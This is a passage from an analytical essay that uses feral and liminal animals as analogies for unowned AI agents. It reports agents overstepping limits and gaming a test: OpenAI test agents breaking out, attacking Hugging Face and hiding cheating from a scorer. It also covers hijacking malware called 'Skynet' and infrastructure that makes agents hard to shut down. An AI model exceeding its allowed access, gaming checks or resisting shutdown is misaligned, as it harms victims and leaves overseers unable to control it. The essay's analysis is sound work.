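Strictly speaking, the pythons are not feral. People kept them in captivity but never domesticated the species by breeding it over many generations to suit human purposes. A python in the Everglades hunts with instincts that evolved in Asia without human help. It is an introduced exotic on Donaldson and Kymlicka's list, and Stone and Stone call it an invasive species, so their model is one of invasion. Some biologists use "feral" more loosely. *Going Wild in the City* includes bullfrogs that escaped from farms and parakeets that now live in German and French cities. The pythons would also qualify under that usage, but "feral" would then mean only that an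 animal's ancestors had escaped or been let go.

The python comparison therefore supports only part of the argument from origin. It helps with the questions of who released a thing and who should pay, but it cannot show that human selection still shapes the thing's behavior. An AI agent has a better claim to be feral than a python in that respect, because people did shape its habits. Stone and Stone also note that python hunters know they are looking for a snake that has no venom and can't fly. Without a licensing record, someone who finds an abandoned machine may not know what it can do.

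### After an agent changes or makes another

Whether origin still predicts an agent's behaviour after many copies or changes is an inference from how software works and from the animal evidence.

If an agent only makes exact copies of itself, its origin should predict its behaviour better than an animal's origin does. The hundredth copy of a set of weights is the same as the first, so it will tend to act the same way in the same circumstances. The Polish mink, by contrast, changed over forty generations in the wild. Boudry and Friederich give most computer viruses as an example of things that multiply without the variation that natural selection needs.

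An agent that writes instructions for its copies is less predictable. The copies have the same weights, so most of the trained habits probably survive, but the goal can shift a little each time, and the copies then differ. Selection can start because administrators delete the copies they notice. Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning that imperfect attempts at control will favour whatever evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. An agent that stays visible and stops when told to would be among the first deleted. Something similar happened to tameness in the rabbits, although in software it might take days.

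Changes to the weights can be more abrupt. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, and a short course of training may remove habits that the original developer worked hard to instil. Nobody can change a cat's instincts that quickly. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI evolution is not very Darwinian because AI systems change in large, designed steps and developers borrow freely from one another's work. These are also reasons to trust ancestry less as a guide to behaviour.

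An agent can even create another that runs on a different model, as the Claude agents in Air and colleagues' experiments did when they installed Qwen. Someone who knew only that a Claude agent had created the new agent could predict its task but might misjudge its behavior, because its trained habits came from Qwen's developers.

### What "feral" adds to "unsupervised"

"Unsupervised" describes an agent's present situation, and "feral" adds that people made it or its ancestors. That history can be useful to know about an animal. Someone who hopes to tame a street cat's kitten, for example, might be helped by knowing that the cat comes from a line people bred. But all agents were made by people or descend from agents that were, so the added meaning can't distinguish one unowned agent from another.

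The details of an agent's history are much more useful than the label "feral." Suppose an administrator finds two agents that nobody directs, one that a shop set up to handle refunds and one that a criminal built to break into computers. Both are feral, but if she knows their histories, she can guess that the first will probably respond to a request about an order and that the second may already have her passwords.

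Those details can go out of date. Biologists long thought Przewalski's horses, from the steppes of Central Asia, were truly wild, until ancient DNA led researchers to conclude that they were feral, descended from horses people had domesticated thousands of years ago, as Gering and colleagues report. Nobody could tell this by watching them. A line of agents that has changed its model and rewritten its instructions several times would be feral in the same sense, but its first owner's records would be little help to an administrator who found it on her server.

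## Two views that reject both categories: lost property and self-governing agents

"Feral" and "liminal" both describe an agent that operates among people without belonging to any of them. A property lawyer might say that such an agent is only between owners, like a purse lying on a pavement until somebody picks it up. Some people who build agents on blockchains think instead that an agent can do without an owner permanently, because it can hold its own money and run where no single person can switch it off.

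### Property waiting for an owner

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) sets out the property view. Frank Fagan, a law professor in Houston, defines "autonomous tools" as useful things that people made and nobody oversees. A wild honeybee works without supervision but isn't a tool in this sense, because nobody made it. Programs qualify, since even a program that another program wrote traces back to a human programmer. The argument that agents are feral starts from the same fact, but Fagan uses it to ask who should own an agent, not how it will behave.

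Fagan would rather find an owner for every agent. His main worry about unowned agents is tax. If an unowned program prepared people's tax returns, its earnings might go untaxed, and it could undercut firms that pay tax. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without instructions, but he had also warned that people might then renounce ownership of their AIs to escape tax while still using them.

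When someone can trace an agent to its maker, Fagan applies accession, the rule that whoever owns a thing also owns what is closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. He imagines a company whose agent, told only to generate profit, sets up its own business using inventions it had kept from the company. Fagan gives that business to the company, because companies that expected to lose such profits would invest less in building agents. He concedes that the connection is debatable. The philosopher David Hume thought that one part of a compound object could count as more important because it existed more separately and independently, and by that standard the agent also has a claim to the business.

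Fagan lists three ways in which an agent can become untraceable:

- The owner loses an agent that carries nothing to identify its owner, like a pet that strays without a tag.
- An agent creates another agent and leaves no information that connects the two.
- The owner makes the agent untraceable on purpose, perhaps by having it pay its bills from an anonymous cryptocurrency address.

Some untraceable agents still have owners. In the third case, the owner may still be giving the agent orders and secretly collecting its profits. Fagan's rules for untraceable agents would therefore take some agents away from owners who are hiding. He would probably see this as an advantage, since he wants somebody to pay the tax and answer for the harm.

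It is less obvious why a careless owner should lose an agent for good. Fagan argues that people who lose things by accident didn't expect to, so the prospect of loss never discouraged them from building. In his example, an agent costs 91 to build and is worth 100. A creator who ignores the risk of losing it will build it, but one who expects a 10% chance of loss values it at only 90 and won't. The argument therefore works only while creators treat the risk as negligible. If agents went missing as often as cats do, a rule that returned them to their makers would encourage more building than a finders-keepers rule would.

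### The newsletter nobody owns

Fagan's running example is an automated newsletter. A program collects news stories from the web, sorts them by topic and emails them to paying subscribers. An online form signs up new customers, and the program can choose stories by tracking which ones people spend the longest reading. Fagan compares it to a vending machine, except that the newsletter restocks itself. If the record of who owns it disappears, the program keeps sending emails and paying its bills, and the subscribers may never notice.

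Who gets the newsletter depends on where it runs. If it runs on a computer in a publisher's basement that no outsider can reach, Fagan would give it to the publisher, because a program on a closed machine almost certainly came from someone who worked there. The law treats some animals similarly. Bees and beavers, which make their homes in fixed places, tend to go to the owner of the land. In *McKee v. Gratz* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court held that live mussels, which hardly move, were in the landowner's possession, unlike wild birds and fish.

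If the newsletter copies itself to a large cloud company's servers and leaves the basement, Fagan applies first possession, the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes control of it. For an encrypted program, that is the first party to get decrypted access and take custody. He does not give the newsletter to the cloud company by default, because the company did nothing to attract it beyond selling its usual service and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. If a code-breaker succeeds, she owns the newsletter and its income, owes the tax, and will probably sell it to a publisher who can make more of it. Other people may have wasted months on the same encryption, but Fagan accepts some waste in order to get the newsletter back into use quickly. If breaking in would cost more than the newsletter is worth, a government or charity could subsidise the attempt.

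Breaking into cloud accounts is a crime. Fagan addresses this obstacle in a footnote, where he says legislators could change the law to allow the capture of untraceable AI. That would be a large change, because a code-breaker often can't know that an account has no owner until she is inside it, and any thief could claim to have thought it was abandoned.

The newsletter might also begin sending fraudulent emails. If it is still in the basement, the publisher can turn off the computer or remove its drives without decrypting anything. If it is hidden among a cloud's ordinary traffic, Fagan proposes a bounty for whoever first captures or eliminates it. A government agency could also pursue it, and no bounty would be paid if the agency succeeded first.

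Stone and Stone take Florida's python bounties as a model. A python hunter can bring in the snake as proof, but deleting a program does not show that no other copy is running. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed eight people with experience of putting agents on decentralised systems, and one developer said it was technically very difficult to prove that an agent had shut down for good. A dishonest hunter could also keep a copy of the captured agent and release it to claim another reward. A bounty might still work for an agent that depends on a single key or account, because the hunter could hand that over.

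### Foxes, beavers and what title does

First possession is also the common-law rule for wild animals, which belong to nobody until someone captures them. In the classic case, *Pierson v Post* (1805), Lodowick Post and his hounds were chasing a fox across waste land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Most judges on New York's Supreme Court of Judicature held that the chase had given Post no right to the fox. He would have needed to deprive it of its "natural liberty" and bring it under his control, for example by trapping it in a net or by wounding it mortally and keeping up the pursuit. The majority feared that a looser rule would cause endless quarrels.

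Judge Livingston disagreed, for reasons similar to Fagan's case for a bounty. Everyone accepted that foxes were a menace to farmers, so Livingston thought the law should encourage people to kill them. He argued that few people would keep hounds and ride all day if a stranger could take the fox at the last moment. Fagan allows that a similar rule of "hot pursuit" might work for agents, but he favors decrypted access because it is easy to check.

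However, decrypted access may not count as capture by the majority's standard. A fox has only one body, so seizing it ends the chase. Someone who decrypts one copy of the newsletter can read it and perhaps run it, but if another copy is still running elsewhere, the newsletter has kept its liberty. The closest equivalent to a net would probably be control of every running copy, or of something all the copies need, such as the only key to their money.

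The animal rule also covers escapes. In English law, as Oxford Law Blogs explains, a beekeeper's rights last only while the bees are in the keeper's possession or have the habit of returning to the hive. A captured wild animal that regains its liberty becomes ownerless again. Fagan expects courts to treat an AI that is hard to trace and slow to recover in much the same way. But a dog missing for a month normally still belongs to its owner. An AI company whose agent had escaped would surely argue that the agent was more like the dog, and since people make every agent, that argument would have some merit. Here an agent's ancestry could matter more than how it lives now.

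Owning a thing does not necessarily mean controlling it. New York State released beavers and made it illegal to disturb them, and the beavers destroyed landowners' valuable trees. According to animallaw.info, the landowners argued that the state owned the beavers and so owed them damages. In *Barrett v. State of New York* (1917), the court agreed that the state owned wild animals "in its sovereign capacity" but held that it did not have to pay. *Anthony v. State* later applied the same rule to a deer that ran into a car. The justices in *McKee v. Gratz* similarly read a Missouri law that gave the state title to game and fish as supporting its power to regulate. New York's title let it punish anyone who trapped a beaver, but it didn't stop the beavers from felling trees.

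Fagan recognizes that title would not give a government control of stray AI. He opposes making the government the default owner because it would have to secure the AI first and, without rivals, would have less reason to hurry. Title does not give private owners control either. The publisher could unplug the basement computer before any court gave the publisher title, and the code-breaker gets title only after she has taken control. Title adds the right to sell the agent, keep its earnings and exclude other people, and it identifies an owner for the tax office. A finder may still prefer to leave the agent where it is if she must also answer for what it has already done.

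Fagan also writes that an agent on Amazon's cloud is not under Amazon's control, but Amazon could still close the agent's account without owning the agent.

The property view is therefore compatible with calling unowned agents liminal, because Fagan's rules determine who may claim an agent, while "liminal" describes how the agent lives if nobody has. Similarly, the law lets people acquire a wild rat by catching it, but the rat goes on living in the wall until someone does.

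### Agents that no single person can stop

EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* uses almost the same example as Fagan. Its newsletter agent writes the content, collects the subscriptions and pays for its own hosting. But EigenCloud, which builds such agents, calls the result a "sovereign agent" and a new kind of entity. *The Agent Economy* (2026) likewise proposes that agents own assets and make binding agreements under identities that don't depend on any human operator. Morrison's *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (2026) drafts a procedure for an agent with no person or organisation behind it to register itself and become eligible for payment. On this view, the newsletter is not lost property that someone needs to claim.

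Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, use the word "sovereign" more carefully. They call an agent sovereign to the extent that no single party can end or override it, which does not imply rightful authority or intelligence. A very capable agent on an ordinary cloud is autonomous but not sovereign, because the cloud company can shut it down. A simple, rigid rule-following program could be highly sovereign if it ran where nobody could interfere with it.

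An agent gets this resistance from the systems it runs on, which Hu and Rong call "infrastructural sovereignty". It relies on several things together:

- **Protected hardware.** Some chips have a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. An agent can keep its keys there, and the chip can produce a cryptographic proof of which program is running, so that outsiders can check that nobody has replaced it.
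- **A wallet.** Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and no bank has to identify the customer. If the key exists only inside the sealed area, only the program there can spend the money.
- **Decentralised hosting.** Many independent owners rent out their computers through a shared network, which pays them in digital tokens. No one company can close the agent's account everywhere.
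- **Income.** The agent has to earn at least what all this costs.

The computer's owner can still unplug it, so the agent also needs a way to restart on another machine. Hu and Rong treat the resulting protection, or "hardness", as a matter of degree. Each layer of an agent's infrastructure, from the cables upwards, gives it some protection, but a failure in any layer can still harm it. For example, its money might be out of everyone's reach, but a social media company could suspend the account it uses to find customers.

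Qu and colleagues add that a fully self-sovereign agent must be able to adapt, because websites change and profitable work can stop being available. The agent would monitor its results, propose changes to its methods or code, test them, and undo any that made things worse. Its developer could then launch it and have no further involvement.

Such an agent would probably not be its own master. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on self-sovereign AI, takes Qu and colleagues' idea of operational independence to include deciding what to do, but their definition requires only that the agent can work without real-time human oversight. They analyze only agents that pursue goals their developers chose and never rewrite those goals. If the developer gives up every means of changing such an agent, then by Chin and colleagues' test nobody directs it, not even the agent, because it can't change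 its goal either.

Many of the first self-sovereign agents would probably have owners. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for the money that an agent's copies earn. Each copy could keep its own earnings, all the copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could pay the developer part of its surplus. They expect the two arrangements that give the developer money to appear earlier, because developers want income. A developer who shares the wallet can also cut off the copies' funds by emptying it. The developer therefore still has a strong claim to own such an agent and some power to stop it, however independently it works.

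### The remaining barriers

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues named earning a living as one of four obstacles to an agent that supports itself over long periods. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark made from freelance projects, on which leading agents completed about 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. That figure is old for AI, and it covers a broad mix of work, including architecture and 3D modelling. As Qu and colleagues point out, an agent needs only one narrow line of work that pays, and it doesn't need to be profitable all the time.

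A second obstacle is that most tests count completed tasks but not what the agent spent on them, so it is hard to know which agents would make a profit. An agent that buys $60 of computing to finish a $50 job passes the test but loses $10.

The other two barriers are reliability and safe self-modification. An agent that works for weeks builds on its own earlier output, so a small mistake can ruin the work within days. If the agent rewrites its own instructions to fix the problem, it may break something that used to work. Qu and colleagues think scaling up models will not be enough to remove these barriers. *On the Loose*, however, suggests that the leading models may already have the abilities that self-sovereignty requires.

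More capable agents would still need computing power. *On the Loose* describes running costs as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. It also distinguishes "rogue" agents from "sovereign" ones by whose machines hold the weights. The agents in the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face were rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, which someone could have unplugged.

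The people Hu and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that agents were then far from independent. One said that most would collapse if someone cut off their data or their access to outside services. Another said that the AI models and the logic connecting them don't run on a blockchain. Hu and Rong say that Spore.fun's agents cannot be terminated by their own developers, but a developer in the interviews said they had a kill switch that stopped any agent whose market value fell for two weeks. The two accounts may be consistent if the switch works automatically and nobody can trigger it at will. The same developer described systems in which one person's key, several people's keys or a community's rules govern an agent's updates. If someone can use such a key to change the agent's goal, that person directs the agent, however independent its hosting is.

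### Sovereignty without a territory

Donaldson and Kymlicka used to apply the word "sovereignty" to wild animals because these animals live apart from people, on their own territory, and manage their lives there. If wolves live in a forest, people who want to build a town there would be moving onto land that is already occupied.

This is almost the reverse of what Hu and Rong mean. According to Donaldson and Kymlicka, wolves have a claim to be left alone, but they can do little to stop a bulldozer. An agent in sealed hardware might be very hard to stop and still have no claim to anything. Hu and Rong draw on the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who distinguishes authority, a right that others recognise, from control, which can rest on force or technology alone. Their agents have some control over their own continuation but no authority, and this control has no bearing on whether people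 ought to leave them running.

The agents also have no territory, only space on other people's machines. Hu and Rong trace how political thinkers tied sovereignty to land. The sociologist Max Weber, for example, defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force within a given territory. The lowest layer in Hu and Rong's scheme consists of cables, data centres and wireless equipment, which companies own and national laws govern.

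An agent's need to buy electricity cannot by itself rule out sovereignty, since a country that imports all its fuel is still sovereign. But the agent is unlike a country because it has no territory of its own. A country burns its imported fuel at home, whereas the agent has to rent or take the space it occupies, which is spread across many places.

A defender of the second view could reply that the blockchain is the territory, since nobody owns all of it and no one person can change its rules. But a forest survives without people, while a blockchain stops when people stop running its computers. Enough of those people acting together can also change its rules. Hu and Rong accept that coordinated action might succeed where no individual could, and that people have some leverage over agents because agents need computing power and money from token markets.

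Decentralised hosting therefore gives an agent about as much independence as a city rat has, and much less than a wolf in the forest has. On this point, the second view's best examples support the comparison with liminal animals.

The answer could change if agents owned and maintained their own power stations, data centres and chip factories. They would then have something like a territory, and the comparison with wolves would be more plausible. *On the Loose* suggests restricting self-sovereign agents' access to real estate and physical machinery, which are much of what they would need to build such a territory.

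## Whether known agents are feral, liminal or both

A city pigeon is both feral and liminal. It is feral because people bred its ancestors in lofts, and liminal because it now lives on ledges and eats dropped food without belonging to anyone. "Feral" describes an animal's origin and "liminal" describes how it lives now, so an unowned agent can also be both.

### Where an agent came from and where it lives

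Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of animal:

| | Lives in human infrastructure | Lives away from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Domesticated origin** | City pigeon | Remote feral herd |
| **Undomesticated origin** | Brown rat | Wolf |

The camels of the Australian desert, for example, are a remote feral herd. They descend from pack animals and rarely meet anyone.

Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that the labels can overlap, because they count city pigeons as liminal despite their ancestry. But ancestry matters elsewhere in their theory. They think people owe liminal animals less than they owe dogs or cows, partly because people never confined liminal animals and bred them to depend on human care. This is true of rats but not of pigeons, so a pigeon might have a claim on people that a rat in the same alley lacks.

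Unowned agents all belong in the pigeon's cell. People trained the models that agents run on, which rules out the bottom row, and every agent needs chips and electricity that people supply, which rules out the right-hand column. By the table's criteria, then, unowned agents are both feral and liminal, but so is any other agent, whatever it does. The left-hand column is also only about place. Liminal animals also support themselves and stay outside human society, and agents differ on both points.

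An agent many generations removed from any human instruction is harder to classify. Suppose the domain trader starts a copy with a slightly different goal, the copy does the same a week later, and the line continues for a year. The fifty-second agent might be selling advertising, or doing something no person would have asked for. It would still be feral by descent, like Przewalski's horses, but an administrator who found it on her server would see it as something close to a rat.

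A line like this would probably switch to newer open-weight models as companies released them, because better models earn more. Its human origin would stay relevant because each switch would replace the line's trained habits with ones a company had only just chosen. Lost racing pigeons similarly bring domestic genes into the city flocks they join. An agent could therefore be fifty-two generations from the last human instruction and a month from the last human training. To get near the rat's cell, a line would have to train its own models from scratch, and even then people would have made its earliest ancestors.

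The column stays the same in this example because the 52nd agent needs electricity as much as the first did. "Liminal" therefore stays informative for longer than "feral".

### Renting and squatting

Donaldson and Kymlicka's social test separates agents that the table groups together. They write that liminal animals don't typically take part in a shared society, including its "economic practices". Unlike a rat, an agent that rents a server takes part in these practices. It has an account and pays its bills, and it may sell translations and refund unhappy customers. It gives and receives on terms that the other side has accepted, which is a large part of a scheme of cooperation. By their test, this counts against calling it liminal.

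It is debatable how much renting from a hosting company counts towards making an agent liminal, because one can trade with a society without belonging to it, as a tourist does when buying lunch. The company also believes that its customer is a person, and it is odd to say that someone cooperates with a party they don't know exists. But an agent that keeps to the same terms of service as everyone else, month after month, takes part in the society more than the tourist does. An agent that rents is probably best described as feral by origin and only doubtfully liminal.

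Expósito Teixeira's tests leave out society, so by them a renting agent that nobody controls would be liminal all the same.

The owner of a compromised machine has not consented to the agent running on it and gets nothing in return, so the agent is not part of a scheme of cooperation. If the agent is also unowned and finds its own resources, it is both feral and liminal under any definition.

Some agents would both steal and trade. One might steal computing power and sell what it makes with it. Another might rent a server in the normal way but pay with somebody else's credit card. The theft should probably decide how to classify these agents, because a scheme that divides burdens among its members can't include a burden that one side never agreed to carry, and trading with a willing partner does nothing for the person the agent stole from.

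### Five cases on the four features

By December 2026 there were enough real agents to compare on origin, dependence, direction and whose machines they use.

| Agent | Origin | Main dependence | Who can direct it | Where it runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's test agents | OpenAI trained them and gave them security tests | One company | OpenAI | OpenAI's computers |
| "Skynet" | Attackers built it to hijack AI systems | Any poorly protected AI system | Its builders, probably | Compromised machines |
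| Kudzu | A person told it to earn money | One person's money | That person | A laptop |
| iLands agents | Customers start them in a company's app | One company, and usually one customer's money | The customer and, to some extent, the company | The company's service |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | Researchers built it for a test | Suitable machines on one network | The researchers | Test machines it broke into |

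The direction column lists somebody for every agent, so none of these agents is unowned. The cases still show which features real agents already have and which combinations of features nobody has yet seen.

### Breaking out without escaping

The OpenAI case is the most serious of the five. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

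METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face's analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the news site The Decoder.

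Despite all that activity, the agents' models stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, and Hyperdimensional adds that the agents made no attempt to find other computing power to run on. In this they resembled a pet cat that steals food from the neighbours but sleeps at home. The attack began to wind down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. METR could not establish why so many stopped then.

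Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes breaking out from full escape. The agents in this case broke out by acting far beyond the limits OpenAI had set, but they did not fully escape, because they still ran on machines OpenAI could switch off.

However, OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. According to a fuller technical report from OpenAI, the company stopped all work with that family of models and locked away the weights on 23 July. On 29 July it found another version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI had the right to stop the agents and physical control of the hardware, which shows that an owner can be in charge of an agent without knowing that it needs attention.

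The incident is also unusually good evidence on whether an agent's history shapes what it does. Agents in training had built an earlier message board in May, and OpenAI cleared it in early July without understanding what it was. New agents rebuilt it within days. According to the technical report, OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks when the first board existed. It had also trained the main model to be highly persistent, and later found that training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating. The agents' behavior looks like an accident of that training, similar to when breeders select for one trait and get another along with it.

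OpenAI also tested how readily its models attacked infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Much of the good behaviour therefore came from what OpenAI put around the model rather than from the weights. Unlike a feral animal, an agent that copied only its weights to another machine might leave most of its tameness behind.

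Unlike city coyotes, which learn to avoid residents, the agents were also not especially wary of people. They had learned to avoid a low score. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that they went to great lengths to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

Access material left in shared storage outlasted the agents that attacked Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found it and used it to regain administrator control of an internal system. They didn't need to be descended from the earlier agents to use it, just as an animal can move into a burrow abandoned by an unrelated one. Removing every agent in a line may therefore not restore a system to its earlier state.

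The OpenAI case did not involve replication, but Guan and colleagues' worm and Air and colleagues' agents both replicated in tests. According to the *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, a website that scores news about such abilities, the worm's test network had 33 machines.

No public case up to December 2026 involves agents that both broke out and copied themselves. OpenAI's agents broke out without being asked to, but did not copy themselves. The agents in the replication tests did copy themselves, but they had been asked to, and they did not break out of anything their researchers wanted them to stay in. This is only partly reassuring, because each group may well have been able to do what the other did.

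### Agents whose owners are hiding

The known agent most like a rat is a malicious program that the security company Symantec found in October 2026 and researchers nicknamed "Skynet". *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes it as designed to run a complete cyberattack without human intervention. It searches the internet for AI systems that their owners have left unprotected, takes them over, and uses them to steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and recruit more machines.

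The figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (2026). The agent's instructions allow it up to 100,000 steps without supervision, and each successful break-in helps pay for the next. While Symantec was studying the campaign, the company's decoy system received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but that total isn't broken down by agent. The campaign was still running in late October.

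Like a rat, this agent supports itself from what it takes without relying on any one supplier, and it lives on machines whose owners never invited it. But Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers built it, and they presumably collect the cryptocurrency. The agent therefore has owners, though they are hidden.

That could change without anyone noticing. If the attackers went to prison or lost interest, and nobody else could change the agent's instructions, the agent would have no director but would still send Symantec's decoy the same requests. Anyone who wanted to know whether it had become unowned would have to investigate the attackers.

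An earlier case shows how completely an owner can stay hidden. MJ Rathbun, an agent that contributed to open-source science software, published a hostile article about a real person. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the victim reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched it between several companies' models so that no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator also kept it running for six days after the article appeared. Before the operator came forward, an outsider could easily have thought that nobody was running the agent.

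The same caution applies to reports of agent activity on websites. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, which investigators believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers then looked for similar places and found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, and the volunteers could not trace most of them to any company.

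Using an abandoned wiki is squatting in almost the ordinary sense of the word, but the agents only left notes there. They ran on chips somewhere else that somebody was paying for, whether or not the volunteers could find out who. Similarly, a rat that eats in one building and sleeps in another can mislead residents of the first about where it lives. The unexplained sites are evidence of unidentified owners, and there is no particular reason to think that any of the agents had no owner.

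### Agents that try to earn a living

An agent could also support itself through honest work instead of theft, but known agents have so far been bad at it. In August 2026, an agent called Kudzu emailed the news site 404 Media to complain about an article. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the email and a linked blog post, Kudzu was running on a laptop and its creator had told it to earn money. It had tried six markets and earned nothing, while its creator had spent $147.17 on computing.

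Kudzu therefore clearly fails the test of self-support. It also had a person who made it, paid for it and could presumably shut it down. That makes it the equivalent of a pet, neither feral nor liminal.

iLands has turned the same arrangement into a business. Customers pay to create agents on its app and hope the agents will earn more than they cost. *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (Koebler, 2026) collects some of the emails these agents send journalists. One email offered, for $600, a story about an agent that had worked for 78 days and made $0. Another agent had received only one order, from the person who created it. A third had roughly 60 cents left and was about to go offline. These emails probably make the agents look less successful than they are, since an agent with plenty of customers has less reason to email journalists.

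At least one sale took place. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an essay from an agent that was looking for freelance work to pay its own running costs. The sale was small, but Bronsdon knew that the seller was an AI agent, which removes one of the doubts about whether a trading agent can take part in a scheme of cooperation.

In Donaldson and Kymlicka's account, liminal animals don't typically look to people for cooperation, whereas the iLands agents seek it constantly. If one of these agents lost its owner and somehow kept running, it would still be trying to do business with people, without success.

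Losing its owner would not be enough to make an agent independent, though, because the company that runs it can still restart it at will, without the customer asking. When Koebler asked iLands about the emails, its founder, Kaixin Tang, restarted customers' agents that had run out of money and stopped.

An agent called Sami comes closer to being on its own. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and left them without instructions or supervision. Five ran out of money and shut down, but Sami took on freelance work and was still running after five months.

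A blog called samiopenlife, which may belong to Sami, casts some doubt on whether the agent paid its own way. According to the title of one post, the blog's agent spent 2,370 and earned 50 over 79 days. If the blog is Sami's and the figures are in dollars, Sami had covered about 2% of its costs, and somebody had given it far more than the original $600. According to the blog, none of the agent's other activities, such as writing articles and building a small publishing platform for AI agents, earns money directly.

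Sami may also still have an owner. The researchers who set it up reported on it five months later, so they have not abandoned it as a family abandons a cat. They chose to stop giving it instructions, which is different from being unable to, and they may well still hold the account that keeps it running.

### The objection that people set the goals

Several experts dislike the word "rogue" for agents like OpenAI's, and their objection also applies to comparisons with animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told PBS that such an agent is essentially no different from a chess program, "just a program pursuing its objectives". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said in the same report that companies train these models to follow instructions, and that doing so can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t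 evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert blames careless engineers and says the system did exactly what they told it to do. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar remark about an incident at Anthropic.

The objection has a lot of truth in it. OpenAI had told its agents to break into software, and they were mostly trying to pass the test. It had also unintentionally given many of them tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board during the incident.

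"Exactly what it was told" is an overstatement, however. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself says that "no human directed" these actions. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they had drifted from their own tasks into work for the group. Others read the message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join. Agents with the same kind of task acted differently, so their instructions alone did not determine what they did. In a much smaller case, a man had only asked his assistant to book a place in a full fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

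So people can set a goal without choosing the means. But even if the critics were completely right, it would make little difference to whether either label applies. A feral animal still carries something people bred into its ancestors, so a goal that came from a person is a reason to call an agent feral. Whether an agent is liminal depends on who controls it now and how it lives, not on where its goal came from. The domain trader, for example, still has the goal its programmer gave it, but nobody directs it now.

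The objection is stronger against loose claims about escape. A rat that leaves a laboratory cage has its own reasons to stay out. OpenAI's agents went out to get test answers and, as far as anyone has reported, had no other use for the outside world. An agent whose goal ends with a test has no reason to stay outside afterwards. The agents most likely to persist are those whose goals have no natural end, such as making money, and people have been freely giving agents that goal.

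### Whether any known agent was unowned

No public report up to early December 2026 describes an agent that clearly had neither an owner nor a director and kept itself running. OpenAI's agents had an owner that shut them down. Skynet persists, but criminals probably run it. Sami has lasted longest with the least direction, but the evidence for its independence is second-hand, and the finances are doubtful. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* gave 16 August 2026 as its best guess for when agents would become autonomous, but that date passed without a documented case.

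The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for a large animal. People learned about MJ Rathbun because it insulted someone, about OpenAI's agents because they broke into a company with a security team, and about the iLands agents because they emailed journalists. An agent that did none of these things could run for a long time without anyone writing about it.

More deliberate cases may be coming. Hyperdimensional reports meetings with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as a kind of performance art or to make a point about the harmlessness of computation. Because those releases are partly meant to attract attention, they would probably get much more of it than an agent whose owner had died. To establish that such an agent was unowned, someone would have to trace its hosting account to the dead customer, check that its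 income came from sales and not from a standing order, and find that no heir or colleague could change its instructions. The hosting company is best placed to start this inquiry, but it has no reason to as long as the bills are paid.

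## Whether an unowned agent has any claim to stay

Suppose the hosting company looks into the domain trader's account and finds that the programmer is dead, the heirs don't want the agent and nobody can change its goal. The company will probably close the account, and few people would think that this wrongs the agent. But Donaldson and Kymlicka developed the liminal category to argue that people wrong a rat or a pigeon when they treat it as having no right to be where it is. If the domain trader is liminal too, someone could argue that it has a similar right.

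### What denizenship includes

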